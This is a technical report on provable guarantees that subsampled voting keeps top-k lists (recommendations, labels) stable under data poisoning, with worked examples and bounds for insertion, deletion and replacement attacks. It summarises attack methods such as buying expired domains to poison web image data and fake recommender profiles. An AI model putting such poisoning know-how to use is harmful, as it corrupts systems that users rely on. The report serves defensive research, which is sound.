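# Certified robustness of top-k selection to data poisoning

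## Subsampled voting and poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes different predictions. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, contrasts this with evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model without changing the model. The damage from poisoning lasts longer because the corrupted model keeps making errors on inputs that nobody has altered.

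Systems that learn from strangers' data are the obvious targets, since anyone can rate films on a film site or put a picture on the web. *SAGE* recounts a result by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. In a collection of 400 million entries, that is about 40,000. Some attackers want to degrade a model's overall performance, while others want to cause particular errors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) traces more than a decade of such attacks, from classical classifiers to large language models.

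One family of defences trains many models, each on a small random part of the data, and combines their predictions by vote. If the attacker can change only a limited number of examples, one can sometimes prove that no such attack can change the result. This report covers such proofs when the result is a list of the k candidates with the most votes, such as ten films for a subscriber or the three most likely labels for a photograph.

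### Inserting, deleting and replacing

A training example is one record of the training data, such as an image with its label or all the ratings of one user. The training data has n examples, and the attacker changes m of them.

An insertion adds a record. For example, m fake accounts on a film site increase the size of the training set from n to n + m. A deletion removes a record, as when a web page that supplied a picture goes offline. A replacement swaps a record for an arbitrary one and leaves n unchanged. Flipping a picture's label is a replacement, and so is slightly retouching the picture while keeping its label. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes attackers who may change features and labels only within set limits from attackers who may substitute points unrelated to the originals. A guarantee against unlimited substitution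 also covers limited changes.

Replacing a training record is equivalent to deleting one record and inserting another, but papers count replacements differently, so an attack budget of 10 can mean different things in different papers. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) measures an attack as the size of the larger of the two training sets, before and after the attack, minus the number of examples they share. Replacing 10 of 1,000 examples leaves 990 in common, so the attack has size 10, the same as ten deletions alone or ten insertions alone. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) counts insertions and deletions separately, so the same 10 replacements count as ten insertions and ten deletions.

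The strength of the provable guarantee also depends on the type of attack. When Jia, Cao and Gong compared attack types on image classifiers, their guarantees were strongest against attackers who only delete examples, since deletion leaves a smaller but still clean training set. They were weakest against replacement, because each replacement removes a clean example and adds a poisoned one. The guarantees against replacement were the same as those against any mixture of deletion, insertion and replacement.

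### The voting procedure

The system that the proofs concern works as follows.

1. Draw a subsample of s of the n training examples at random.
2. Train a model on the subsample, with any learning algorithm. This is a base model.
3. Record the b candidates that the base model chooses for the user or input in question.
4. Repeat with fresh subsamples, many times.
5. Output the k candidates that the base models chose most often.

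For a classifier, b and k are both 1, so each base model predicts one label and the most common label is the output. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version for lists, for use in recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. In that version b and k can differ, so each base model can recommend one film while the user sees ten.

A candidate's selection probability is the probability that a base model trained on a random subsample selects that candidate. This probability also accounts for any randomness in the learning algorithm. If every base model selects exactly b candidates, the selection probabilities of all candidates add up to b.

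The analysis assumes that the system ranks candidates by their exact selection probabilities. No operator could compute these by brute force, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 examples out of 1,000. In practice, the operator trains perhaps a thousand base models and estimates the probabilities from their vote counts, so the guarantee must account for statistical error in those estimates.

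### Five films as a running example

Suppose that a film site has the ratings of n = 1000 users. Each base model trains on s = 50 of them and names one film for a certain subscriber (b = 1), and the site shows the subscriber the two films named most often (k = 2). There are five candidates:

| Candidate | Selection probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.45 |
| B | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 |
| D | 0.06 |
| E | 0.04 |

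The list is A and B. With 1,000 base models, the expected counts are about 450 votes for A, 350 for B and 100 for C. B, in last place on the list, leads C, the highest-ranked outsider, by 0.25. An attacker must move at least one outsider above A or B to change the list, and two to replace both A and B. Each base model has only one vote, so a vote for C cannot also go to D.

The example simplifies by assuming that the selection probabilities are known exactly and that every base model votes. In PORE, a base model recommends nothing to a user whose ratings are not in its subsample. With the numbers above, a subscriber would get recommendations from only one base model in twenty, so the selection probabilities would add up to 0.05 instead of 1.

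### The hit probability and three ways of drawing

Voting helps because most base models are trained on subsamples that contain no poisoned records. Each subsample is drawn by choosing positions in the training set at random, and replacing the records at some positions does not change which positions are drawn. If a draw includes none of the altered positions, the subsample is identical to the one that would have been drawn without the attack. The same learning algorithm then produces the same model, or the same distribution of models if training is itself random, so the attack does not affect that model's vote, whatever the altered records contain.

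The hit probability, written Δ, is the chance that a random subsample contains at least one changed training example. By replacing examples, the attacker can affect only that fraction of the votes. The certificates assume the worst case, in which one changed example gives the attacker full control of a base model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call that assumption pessimistic, and for most learning algorithms it surely is, but it allows the guarantee to hold for any learning algorithm.

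Δ depends on m, on s and, slightly, on how the system draws the subsample. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) lists three common methods. Differential privacy, the paper's field, limits what a computation's output can reveal about any one person. It relies on the same observation, that an output cannot reveal anything about a person whose record was not in the subsample.

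Drawing without repeats, as PORE does, gives a subsample of exactly s different examples. Drawing with repeats means picking one example at random s times, so the same example can appear more than once. Most papers call these two methods sampling "without replacement" and "with replacement", but this report says "repeats" to avoid confusion with the replacement attack. The remaining method, Poisson subsampling, includes each training example independently with probability s/n, so the size of the subsample varies around s. In the running example, it would usually fall between about 36 and 64.

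For an attacker who replaces m examples, the formulas and their values at n = 1000 and s = 50 are:

| Way of drawing | Hit probability Δ | m = 1 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without repeats | 1 − C(n − m, s) / C(n, s) | 0.050 | 0.403 |
| With repeats | 1 − (1 − m/n)^s | 0.049 | 0.395 |
| Each example independently | 1 − (1 − s/n)^m | 0.050 | 0.401 |

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n, so the fraction in the top row is the share of subsamples that contain only unchanged examples. In the middle row, each of the s draws must pick an unchanged example. In the bottom row, each of the m changed examples must be left out. Drawing with repeats gives the lowest figures because some of its fifty draws pick an example already drawn, so the subsample has fewer distinct examples.

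These differences are small, but the drawing method matters more when the attack changes the size of the training set. With ten insertions and a fixed subsample size, each genuine user's chance of inclusion drops from 50/1000 to 50/1010, which also changes the odds of drawing a clean subsample. If the system includes each example independently at a fixed rate, the genuine users' chances stay the same. Balle and colleagues stress that the drawing method should suit the kind of change it guards against. They pair independent drawing with additions and removals, and drawing without repeats with substitutions.

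The table also shows that poisoned examples can be a small minority of the training set and still appear in most subsamples. In the running example, changing 14 examples, or 1.4% of the data, already pushes the hit probability above one half under all three ways of drawing. Jia, Cao and Gong explain the strength of voting by remarking that most subsamples contain no poisoned examples when these are a minority of the training set, but the attacker's share of the data has to be small compared with 1/s. This is why these systems use small subsamples, even though a model trained on 50 examples is usually worse than one trained on 1,000. On image data, Jia, Cao and Gong found that larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without an attack, but guarantees that weakened faster as m grew.

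### From bagging to certificates

The procedure descends from bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which Breiman (1996) introduced in *Bagging Predictors*. Breiman wanted more accurate predictions and was not concerned with attackers. Bagging trains many versions of a predictor on random redraws of the training set, then averages their numerical outputs or takes a vote among their labels. Breiman's *Arcing classifiers* describes each redraw as n picks, with repeats allowed, from the n examples. Redraws of that size offer little of the protection described above, because a single changed example lands in about 63% of them when n = 1000. The later certificates depend on making the redraw size s much smaller than n.

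Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, used bagging as a defence against poisoning. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the resampling favours ordinary examples over unusual ones. They tested the defence on a widely used spam filter and on a detector of intrusions into web services, and called the preliminary results promising, but they proved no guarantees for attacks they had not tested.

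Certificates are needed because an attacker can study a defence that has survived every known attack and design a new attack around it. In recommender systems, for example, several defences detect fake users by the statistical pattern of their ratings, and attackers have responded by giving fake users ratings that fit the normal pattern. Jia, Liu and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game.

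A certificate is a proof that the output keeps a stated property under every attack within the budget m, including attacks not yet devised. The defender trains the base models on the clean data, counts the votes, and calculates how far any m changes could move them, without running any attacks. The proof also does not rely on secrecy. PORE assumes an attacker who can see the genuine users' ratings, the algorithm and its parameters. The certificate does not cover an attack of size m + 1, and a failure to certify does not show that a successful attack exists.

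Jia, Cao and Gong derived the first certificates for bagging. For each test input, they compute the largest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that provably cannot change the winning label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, they trained 1,000 base models on 100 examples each. They certified a correct label for 91.1% of the test images against any 100 changes, allowing for a one-in-a-thousand chance of statistical error. By the formula above, 100 changes would put a changed example in about 15% of the subsamples.

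Earlier certificates against poisoning were weak. On the smaller task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, bagging certified 96.95% of the test images against 50 changes. The earlier methods, which relied on differential privacy or on random flipping of features and labels, certified none. Levine and Feizi worked at the same time on a related method, in which a fixed rule divides the training set into separate parts.

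In 2023, Jia, Liu and colleagues extended the approach from single labels to recommended lists, where the attacker adds fake users. An attack might remove one film from a list of ten and leave the other nine, so a guarantee that covers only completely unchanged lists would miss this partial robustness. They therefore proved that at least a certain number of the recommended films stay on the list, whatever ratings the fake users give.

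## What it means for a top-k list to survive poisoning

When a classifier outputs one label, surviving an attack means the label stays the same. A list of k candidates can change in several ways, and some of them do little harm. If A and B swap places in the running example, the subscriber still sees both films. If E displaces B, the subscriber loses a suitable film and E gets undeserved publicity. A certificate for lists must therefore specify which property of the list it protects.

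### Five properties of the list

An operator might want any of these properties to hold under every attack within the budget m:

- the list has the same k candidates in the same order;
- the list has the same k candidates, in any order;
- one named candidate stays in the list;
- the list contains at least v candidates from a given set;
- a candidate chosen by the attacker stays out of the list.

The table compares them on five lists that an attack might produce when the clean list is A, B.

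| List after the attack | Same order | Same two films | A stays in | At least one of A and B stays in | C stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A, D | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A, C | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| B, D | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| D, E | no | no | no | no | yes |

If the order of the list is unchanged, so is the set, and if the set is unchanged, every film on the clean list stays in and every other film stays out. However, the same set can appear in a different order, and the set can change even if a particular film stays in or out. For instance, C can stay out while both of the original films disappear.

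The top-k set can be provably safe even when its order is not. If the attacker replaces two of the 1,000 users, the hit probability is 0.098, so the attack can redirect at most that share of the votes. Moving all of those votes from A to B would lower A to 0.352 and raise B to 0.448, reversing their order. But B cannot fall below 0.252 and C cannot rise above 0.198, so C cannot displace B. The other items outside the set start with fewer votes than C, and A starts with more than B, so the set cannot change.

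Jia and colleagues built PORE around the fourth property. For a set G of candidates, they call v a certified intersection size if the list provably contains at least v members of G under every attack within the budget:

min over all attacks of |G ∩ list after the attack| ≥ v

G can be any set, so this definition includes three of the other properties as special cases. If G contains only film A and v = 1, the definition guarantees that A stays in the list. If G is the clean list and v = k, the set is unchanged. If G contains every film except C and v = k, C stays out because other films fill all k places. Preserving the order takes more than one such guarantee, because the order survives exactly when the top candidate, the top two, and so on up to the top k all survive as sets.

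A certified intersection size can be positive even when no single film is safe. Suppose the attacker replaces five users, which gives a hit probability of 0.227. Moving 0.18 of the votes from A to C leaves A at 0.27, behind B at 0.35 and C at 0.28, so A drops out. Moving 0.13 from B to C removes B instead. To remove both, the attacker would need two outsiders that each beat A and B. After losing 0.227, A and B still have at least 0.573 together, so at least one of them has 0.286 or more. Any two outsiders have at most 0.387 together, so the weaker one has at most 0.194. At least one of the original films therefore always stays, although we can't know in advance which one. A later section gives the theorem for computing v in general.

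### Certified precision and recall

Jia and colleagues use the intersection size in two ways. When G is the clean list, v is the number of recommendations no attack can remove. When G is the set of films the user likes, v is the number of suitable films the list is sure to contain. Nobody observes true preferences directly, so the PORE experiments train on 75% of each user's ratings and use the films in the remaining 25% as G. This is a rough substitute, since people also rate films they dislike.

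The second choice of G turns the usual measures of recommendation quality into guarantees. Let x be the number of films that the list shares with G. Precision is the share of the list that belongs to G, or x/k. Recall is the share of G that appears in the list, or x/|G|. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to 2x/(|G| + k). An attack can change x but neither k nor |G|, and all three measures increase with x. Since x is at least v under any attack within the budget, the guarantees are:

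- certified precision: v/k
- certified recall: v/|G|
- certified F1 score: 2v/(|G| + k)

For a list of ten films, a user with 25 held-out films and v = 3, the certified precision, recall and F1 score are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.17. Each system-wide figure is the average over genuine users.

The two uses of the intersection size can lead to quite different assessments of the same attack. If the subscriber in the running example likes A and C, an attack that replaces B with C changes half the list but raises its precision from 0.5 to 1. Conversely, a list of unsuitable films can be perfectly robust and have a certified precision of zero.

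If at least v of the k original films survive, the attack has removed at most k − v films, so the number of suitable films falls by at most k − v. For example, if a list of ten films has four suitable ones and at least eight of the ten survive, at least two suitable films remain. Certifying the suitable films directly can give a stronger guarantee, because the attacker may be unable to remove exactly those films.

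### Keeping the attacker's candidate out

*Spattack* (2025), a paper on poisoning recommender systems, distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower the overall quality of recommendations, from targeted attacks, which promote chosen items. It describes targeted attacks as stealthier and usually more harmful, since users may not notice them. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) uses the terms "push" and "nuke" for raising and lowering an item's popularity. Attackers can nuke an item by pushing others until it drops off the list.

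The PORE certificate covers untargeted attacks. PORE leaves attacks that promote an item to future work, where the goal would be an upper limit on the number of genuine users to whom the system recommends the attacker's item.

Such a limit would be useful because an attacker can promote an item with very few fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025) promotes an item through a second item that links it to the intended audience. The attack increased the target's exposure with fake profiles equal to as little as 0.05% of users, or about three accounts on a site with 6,000 users. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker refines the fake profiles by watching what the system recommends to them. The measure of success is whether the target appears in genuine users' top-k lists.

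Later work has only partly closed the gap. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the PORE guarantee to attackers whose fake users can each rate only a limited number of items. PORE lets each fake user rate every item, which means 1,682 films in one of its datasets. The newer method randomly drops each user with probability p and each rating with probability q. If each of m fake users has at most t ratings, all the fake ratings disappear with probability at least (p + (1 − p)q^t)^m. The certificate still concerns the overlap with the user's true preferences and does not address promotion.

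In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify that a chosen output stays out, but only when a single winner is selected. They call resistance to any change "stability" and resistance to a specified harmful output "validity". Like Levine and Feizi, they train each model on a separate part of the data, so changing one example affects at most one vote. They then calculate how many votes an attacker must move from the leading candidates to the target for the target to win.

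The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose 100 such models cast 45 votes for A, 35 for B, 10 for C, 6 for D and 4 for E. Changing five votes can tie B with A, but tying E with both A and B takes 24. With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified the commands that an AI agent sends to other software against attackers who change up to 0.5% of the training data.

PORE's theorem implies more about longer lists than PORE claims. It holds for any set G, including the set of all films except the target, so it can prove that the target stays off one subscriber's list. If the attacker replaces three users in the running example, C can reach 0.243 while B falls to 0.207, so C may enter the list. E can reach only 0.183, so it stays out. The same reasoning works for the fake users that PORE considers. The number of subscribers for whom the proof fails is an upper limit on the target's audience after the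 attack, the limit Jia and colleagues were asking for.

The PORE experiments do not measure how low this limit would be. It is probably loose, because it allows the attacker to design different fake users against each subscriber, whereas a real attacker must use the same fake users against all of them.

### Stability when one training example is missing

A guarantee against every possible attack is demanding, and lists often change without an attack. When two candidates are nearly tied for the last place on the list, a small change in the data can swap them. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a list changes when one training example is missing. Its approach allows the output to contain more than k candidates when the scores are close.

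A method has top-k stability δ if, for every dataset of n examples, the output on the full data shares at least k candidates with the output after dropping one example, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the n possible drops. This requires scores that do not move much. Write w for the vector of all candidates' scores. The scoring method is (ε, δ)-stable if at most a fraction δ of the drops move w by a distance of ε or more. The inflated top-k set is then:

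{ j : dist(w, C_j) < ε }, where C_j = { x : x_j ≥ x_(k+1) + ε/√2 }

Here x_(k+1) is the (k + 1)th largest score in x, so C_j consists of the score vectors that put candidate j in the top k by some margin. The inflated set contains every candidate that could reach the top k by that margin if the scores moved by less than ε. It always includes the ordinary top k. It has exactly k members when the kth score exceeds the next by at least ε/√2, and otherwise also includes one or more candidates with scores close behind.

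In the running example, each user is in 5% of the subsamples. The other 95% are distributed as if that user did not exist, so deleting the user shifts at most 0.05 of the selection probability from some films to others. That moves the scores by at most 0.05√2, or about 0.071. If ε is just above this value, the required lead is just above 0.05. B leads C by 0.25, so the output is still A and B. If B led C by only 0.03, the output would be A, B and C.

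Theorem 4 of the paper states that an (ε, δ)-stable scoring method followed by the inflated top-k has top-k stability δ. The main step is to show that any two score vectors less than ε apart have inflated sets with at least k members in common. If they had fewer, we could remove the common members from both vectors and look for the single best candidate among the rest. An earlier result for k = 1 guarantees that the two inflated answers to this smaller problem share a candidate. That candidate must also belong to both inflated top-k sets, which is a contradiction because all common members were removed.

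The inflated top-k is also provably optimal in one respect. It returns exactly k candidates whenever another rule does, provided that rule includes the ordinary top k, treats all candidates alike and guarantees the same overlap. To see why, suppose such a rule returns exactly k candidates, and swap the scores of the kth candidate and a lower one. The rule's outputs before and after the swap share only k − 1 members, so the two score vectors must be at least ε apart. The two candidates' scores must therefore differ by at least ε/√2, and with that gap the inflated top-k also returns exactly k candidates. The result does not show that the inflated sets are as small as possible when they contain more than k candidates.

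Liang and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public competition dataset with 17,770 films. In each of 100 trials, they drew 1,000 users, ranked the films by a slightly adjusted average rating, and dropped each user in turn. They set ε to 0.01. The table gives the share of drops for which the lists before and after had fewer than k films in common.

| k | Ordinary list, average (worst trial) | Inflated list, average (worst trial) | Average length of inflated list |
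|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% (53.5%) | 0.4% (2.1%) | 5.33 |
| 20 | 12.1% (85.3%) | 0.9% (3.8%) | 21.22 |
| 100 | 39.3% (91.5%) | 1.2% (6.3%) | 103.20 |

For k = 20, adding about one film on average made failures more than ten times rarer. The ordinary lists were also less fragile than the table suggests. When one film in a list of twenty is replaced, the old and new lists share 19 of 21 distinct films, a ratio of 0.905. The average ratio over all drops was 0.988, roughly as expected if almost every failure replaced a single film. An intersection guarantee can require only 19 of the 20 films to stay, which would have avoided most of these failures.

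Top-k stability is much weaker than a certificate against poisoning. It concerns one missing example, whereas an attacker may insert or replace many. It also allows exceptions: with 1,000 users and δ = 0.01, deleting any one of ten particular users may still break the overlap, and an attacker would look for those ten. Finally, the output may be too long for a page with exactly k places. However, the stability guarantee holds for every dataset, while a certificate applies to one dataset and must be calculated separately for each subscriber.

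### Attacks on a system in use

Several other papers certify top-k lists against evasion, the manipulation of a trained model's inputs. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and output the k most frequent labels. They prove that a named label stays in the top k as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than a calculated radius. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, the correct label provably stayed in first place for 46.6% of test images, in the top three for 57.8% and in the top five for 62.8% under any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5.

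A version for attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount is closer to subsampled voting. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, keep a random selection of pixels in each copy of the image and blank out the rest. The attack affects only copies that retain a changed pixel, so the same formula gives the hit probability, with pixels in place of training examples. The correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of ImageNet images when the attacker could change any five pixels, compared with 9.0% when the guarantee from random noise was converted to pixel changes.

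These certificates use similar mathematics but offer no protection against poisoning, because they assume the trained model is fixed and protect its output for one image at a time. A poisoning certificate assumes that the attacker does not change the input.

In web search, the attacker may own one of the candidates, such as a low-ranked page, and edit its text to move it up the results. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines certified top-k robustness as the guarantee that no document below position k can enter the top k through a limited number of word changes. The system hides random words in many copies of a document and averages the relevance scores. The paper reports certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of the text.

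Those certificates are doubtful. According to the paper's derivation, an edit can raise the average score by at most the hit probability times the average score of the affected copies, but the printed theorem also divides this bound by the number of possible ways to hide the words, which makes it far too small. The certification algorithm also estimates the average score from the original document, although the attacker's wording could score higher. It is unclear how many of the reported certificates would hold under a corrected bound.

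## The worst-case selection probability of one candidate

To certify a list, the defender needs the lowest and highest selection probabilities each candidate can have after an attack. Both follow from the number of changed examples and p, the candidate's selection probability on the clean data. This step does not involve the other candidates or b, because each base model either chooses the given candidate or does not.

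### Replaced examples

Suppose the attacker replaces m of the n training examples. The candidate's clean selection probability has two parts:

p = q + h

The probability that a random subsample's base model chooses the candidate is q + h, where q is the part from subsamples that contain none of the m examples and h is the part from subsamples that contain at least one.

A replacement does not affect the subsamples that contain none of the m examples, so q stays fixed. The attacker may turn all the other votes, a share Δ, towards the candidate or away from it. The new selection probability is therefore

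p′ = q + h′, with 0 ≤ h′ ≤ Δ

The defender knows p but not how it splits into q and h. Since h is at most Δ, q is at least p − Δ, and it cannot be negative. Since q is at most p, p′ is at most p + Δ, and no probability exceeds 1. This gives the bounds:

max(0, p − Δ) ≤ p′ ≤ min(1, p + Δ)

In the running example, replacing three users gives Δ = 0.143. B's selection probability can then move from 0.35 to anywhere between 0.207 and 0.493, and C's from 0.10 to anywhere between 0 and 0.243. The table shows how the bounds widen as the attack grows when the site draws without repeats.

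| m | ms/n | Δ | Range of B | Range of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.300 to 0.400 | 0.050 to 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.252 to 0.448 | 0.002 to 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.207 to 0.493 | 0 to 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.164 to 0.536 | 0 to 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.227 | 0.123 to 0.577 | 0 to 0.327 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.265 | 0.085 to 0.615 | 0 to 0.365 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.302 | 0.048 to 0.652 | 0 to 0.402 |
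| 8 | 0.40 | 0.338 | 0.012 to 0.688 | 0 to 0.438 |

The attacker controls only a share Δ of the votes, but B's range is 2Δ wide because the defender doesn't know q. For any given three users, B's new probability lies between q and q + Δ, a range only Δ wide. If their subsamples had voted for B at the same rate as the rest, q would be 0.300, and B's new probability would be between 0.300 and 0.443. The 2Δ range also covers an attacker who picks the three users whose subsamples gave B the most votes.

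The bounds only move apart as m grows, so the bounds for m changes also hold for any smaller attack. Both bounds rise with p, so a defender who has only an estimated range for p can use its lower end to compute the lower bound and its upper end to compute the upper bound.

### How large the hit probability is

On average, a subsample contains ms/n changed examples, however the system draws it. The hit probability Δ cannot exceed this average, because a subsample with several changed examples counts once towards Δ but several times towards the average. When ms/n is small, few subsamples contain more than one changed example, so Δ nearly equals ms/n.

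With three replaced users, the average number of replaced users per subsample is 0.15. Each of the three possible pairs appears together in about 0.245% of the subsamples. Subtracting these double counts gives 0.1426, close to the exact Δ of 0.1428. Because of this overlap, the eighth replaced user adds only 0.035 to Δ, while the first adds 0.050. At m = 10, the average is 0.5 and Δ is 0.403.

The way of drawing changes Δ only slightly, and the bounds with it:

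| Way of drawing | Δ at m = 10 | Range of A at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without repeats | 0.403 | 0.047 to 0.853 |
| With repeats | 0.395 | 0.055 to 0.845 |
| Each example independently | 0.401 | 0.049 to 0.851 |

Δ is 1 − (1 − m/n)^s for drawing with repeats and 1 − (1 − s/n)^m for independent draws. Swapping m and s turns one formula into the other, so the two methods give the same Δ when m = s. Drawing with repeats gives the smaller Δ when m < s, as in the running example, and independent drawing gives the smaller Δ when m > s. Drawing without repeats never gives a smaller Δ than either.

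In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the difference when m is far above s. They trained classifiers on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, with ten images per subsample. The share of test images with a certified label fell to zero at 855 changes without repeats, 857 with repeats and 868 with independent draws. Independent draws make some subsamples very small, but more than 994 of the 1,000 had over three images. On harder tasks with larger subsamples, the three methods performed almost identically.

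### Inserted examples

Now suppose the attacker adds m fake users, and the site still draws s users without repeats, this time from n + m. The probability that a subsample contains only genuine users is

t = C(n, s) / C(n + m, s)

Given that a subsample contains only genuine users, every group of s genuine users is equally likely, just as before the attack. Its base model therefore chooses the candidate with probability p. The attacker may control all the other votes, so

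tp ≤ p′ ≤ tp + 1 − t

Three fake users give t = 0.858. B's selection probability then stays between 0.300 and 0.443, and C's between 0.086 and 0.228. These ranges are narrower than those for three replaced users because insertion removes nobody. The defender knows exactly how the genuine subsamples vote, so only the votes of the remaining share, 1 − t, are uncertain. The bounds also always lie between 0 and 1, so they need no cut-off.

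The same formula holds for the other sampling methods, with t = (n/(n + m))^s for sampling with replacement and t = (1 − s/n)^m for drawing each data point independently at a fixed rate.

In PORE, Jia and colleagues obtain a smaller upper bound because only subsamples that contain the subscriber can produce a vote. After the attack, these are a share s/(n + m) of all subsamples, and a share t·s/n of all subsamples contain the subscriber and no fake user. The attacker controls the difference, so the upper bound is

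p′ ≤ tp + s/(n + m) − t·s/n

Without this correction, the defender could certify nothing in the running example. Under PORE's rule, the selection probabilities would shrink to a twentieth of their values, leaving B with 0.0175 and C with 0.005. With three fake users, C could rise to at most 0.011, and B could not fall below 0.015. The uncorrected bound would allow C to reach 0.147, which is more than all five films have together.

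### Deleted examples

Deletion leaves n − m examples. The subsamples that remain possible are exactly the old ones that contain none of the deleted examples, and they are still equally likely. They had total probability 1 − Δ before the attack, so the candidate's new selection probability is

p′ = q / (1 − Δ)

As with replacement, q lies between p − Δ and p. Hence

(p − Δ) / (1 − Δ) ≤ p′ ≤ p / (1 − Δ)

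with cut-offs at 0 and 1. The formula for Δ is the same as for replacement, and these bounds also hold for the other two ways of drawing.

Deletion can raise a film's probability even though the attacker adds no votes. If the subsamples containing the deleted users had all voted for other films, B would keep all its votes, and its share of the remaining votes would rise above 0.35. The table compares the three attacks for m = 3.

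| Attack | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range of B | Range of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | p − Δ | p + Δ | 0.207 to 0.493 | 0 to 0.243 |
| Inserting | tp | tp + 1 − t | 0.300 to 0.443 | 0.086 to 0.228 |
| Deleting | (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ) | p/(1 − Δ) | 0.242 to 0.408 | 0 to 0.117 |

The replacement bounds also follow from the other two, since a replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. The insertion starts from n − m examples, so its t is C(n − m, s)/C(n, s), which equals 1 − Δ. Multiplying the deletion bounds by 1 − Δ gives p − Δ and p, and adding Δ to the upper bound gives p + Δ.

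### Ordering subsamples by likelihood ratio

In their paper on bagging, Jia and colleagues derive their bounds from a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The lemma concerns statistical tests for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation. Here the observation is a subsample, and the two distributions are those of a random subsample before and after the attack.

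For each possible subsample, divide its probability after the attack by its probability before. This likelihood ratio takes only three values. Write n′ for the size of the training set after the attack. With draws without repeats, the values are:

| Contents of the subsample | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one removed example | 1/C(n, s) | 0 | 0 |
| Only unchanged examples | 1/C(n, s) | 1/C(n′, s) | C(n, s)/C(n′, s) |
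| At least one new example | 0 | 1/C(n′, s) | infinite |

The candidate's p′ is lowest when its votes come from the subsamples with the lowest ratios, taken in increasing order until their total probability before the attack reaches p. With three replaced users, the first 0.143 of B's probability comes from subsamples that contain a removed user, and the attack eliminates these votes. The remaining 0.207 comes from unchanged subsamples, whose ratio is 1, so B keeps all of it.

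p′ is highest when B gets the votes from all subsamples that contain a new user. These subsamples have probability zero before the attack, so they use up none of B's 0.35, and they add 0.143 after it. B's original votes then all come from unchanged subsamples, so they remain after the attack and bring the total to 0.493.

The lemma states that no other assignment of votes gives a result below the lower bound or above the upper bound. For the lower bound, moving votes from subsamples with a high ratio to subsamples with a low ratio, while keeping their total probability before the attack the same, leaves p unchanged and cannot increase p′. Repeating such moves turns any assignment into the one above.

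*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses the same three groups of subsamples to protect a trained classifier from manipulated inputs. The inputs are 3D point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface, and the attacker modifies, adds or deletes points. One trained classifier can cast all the votes because each vote uses a random selection of points rather than of training examples. On ModelNet40, a benchmark of 3D objects, votes from selections of 16 points gave a provably correct label for 69.7% of the test clouds when the attacker could modify any 30 points. An ordinary classifier labelled none correctly under an actual attack of that size.

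Both proofs assign whole subsamples to a label, so they first round p to a multiple of the probability of one subsample. In the running example, rounding changes p by less than 10^−84. A randomised learning algorithm can split its vote on a subsample, and the bounds then hold without rounding.

### A recommender that reaches the bounds

The lower bound is exact only if base models vote for B whenever their subsample contains one of three particular users. Jia and colleagues prove tightness by simply defining a learning algorithm that looks up its answer according to the subsample's group, but an ordinary nearest-neighbour recommender can behave in the same way.

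Suppose each base model finds the user in its subsample whose ratings are most like the subscriber's and selects that user's favourite film. Suppose also that the three users most like the subscriber all favour B. Every base model whose subsample contains at least one of these three users then selects B, and such subsamples account for 0.143 of B's selection probability of 0.35.

The attacker replaces the three users with fake ones who copy the subscriber's ratings exactly and give C the highest score. Each subsample with a fake user now votes for C. B's selection probability falls to its lower bound, 0.207, and C's rises to its upper bound, 0.243.

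The other attacks reach their bounds too. If the attacker only deletes the three users, B falls to 0.242 and C rises to 0.117. If the attacker leaves them in place and inserts three copies of the subscriber, each favouring C, C rises to 0.228. Every other film keeps the share t of its votes, which is its lower bound under insertion.

A defender who wants narrower bounds for a single candidate therefore needs more information, such as how the learning algorithm works or which users' subsamples produced which votes. With this recommender, one poisoned example actually controls a whole base model.

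### Total variation distance

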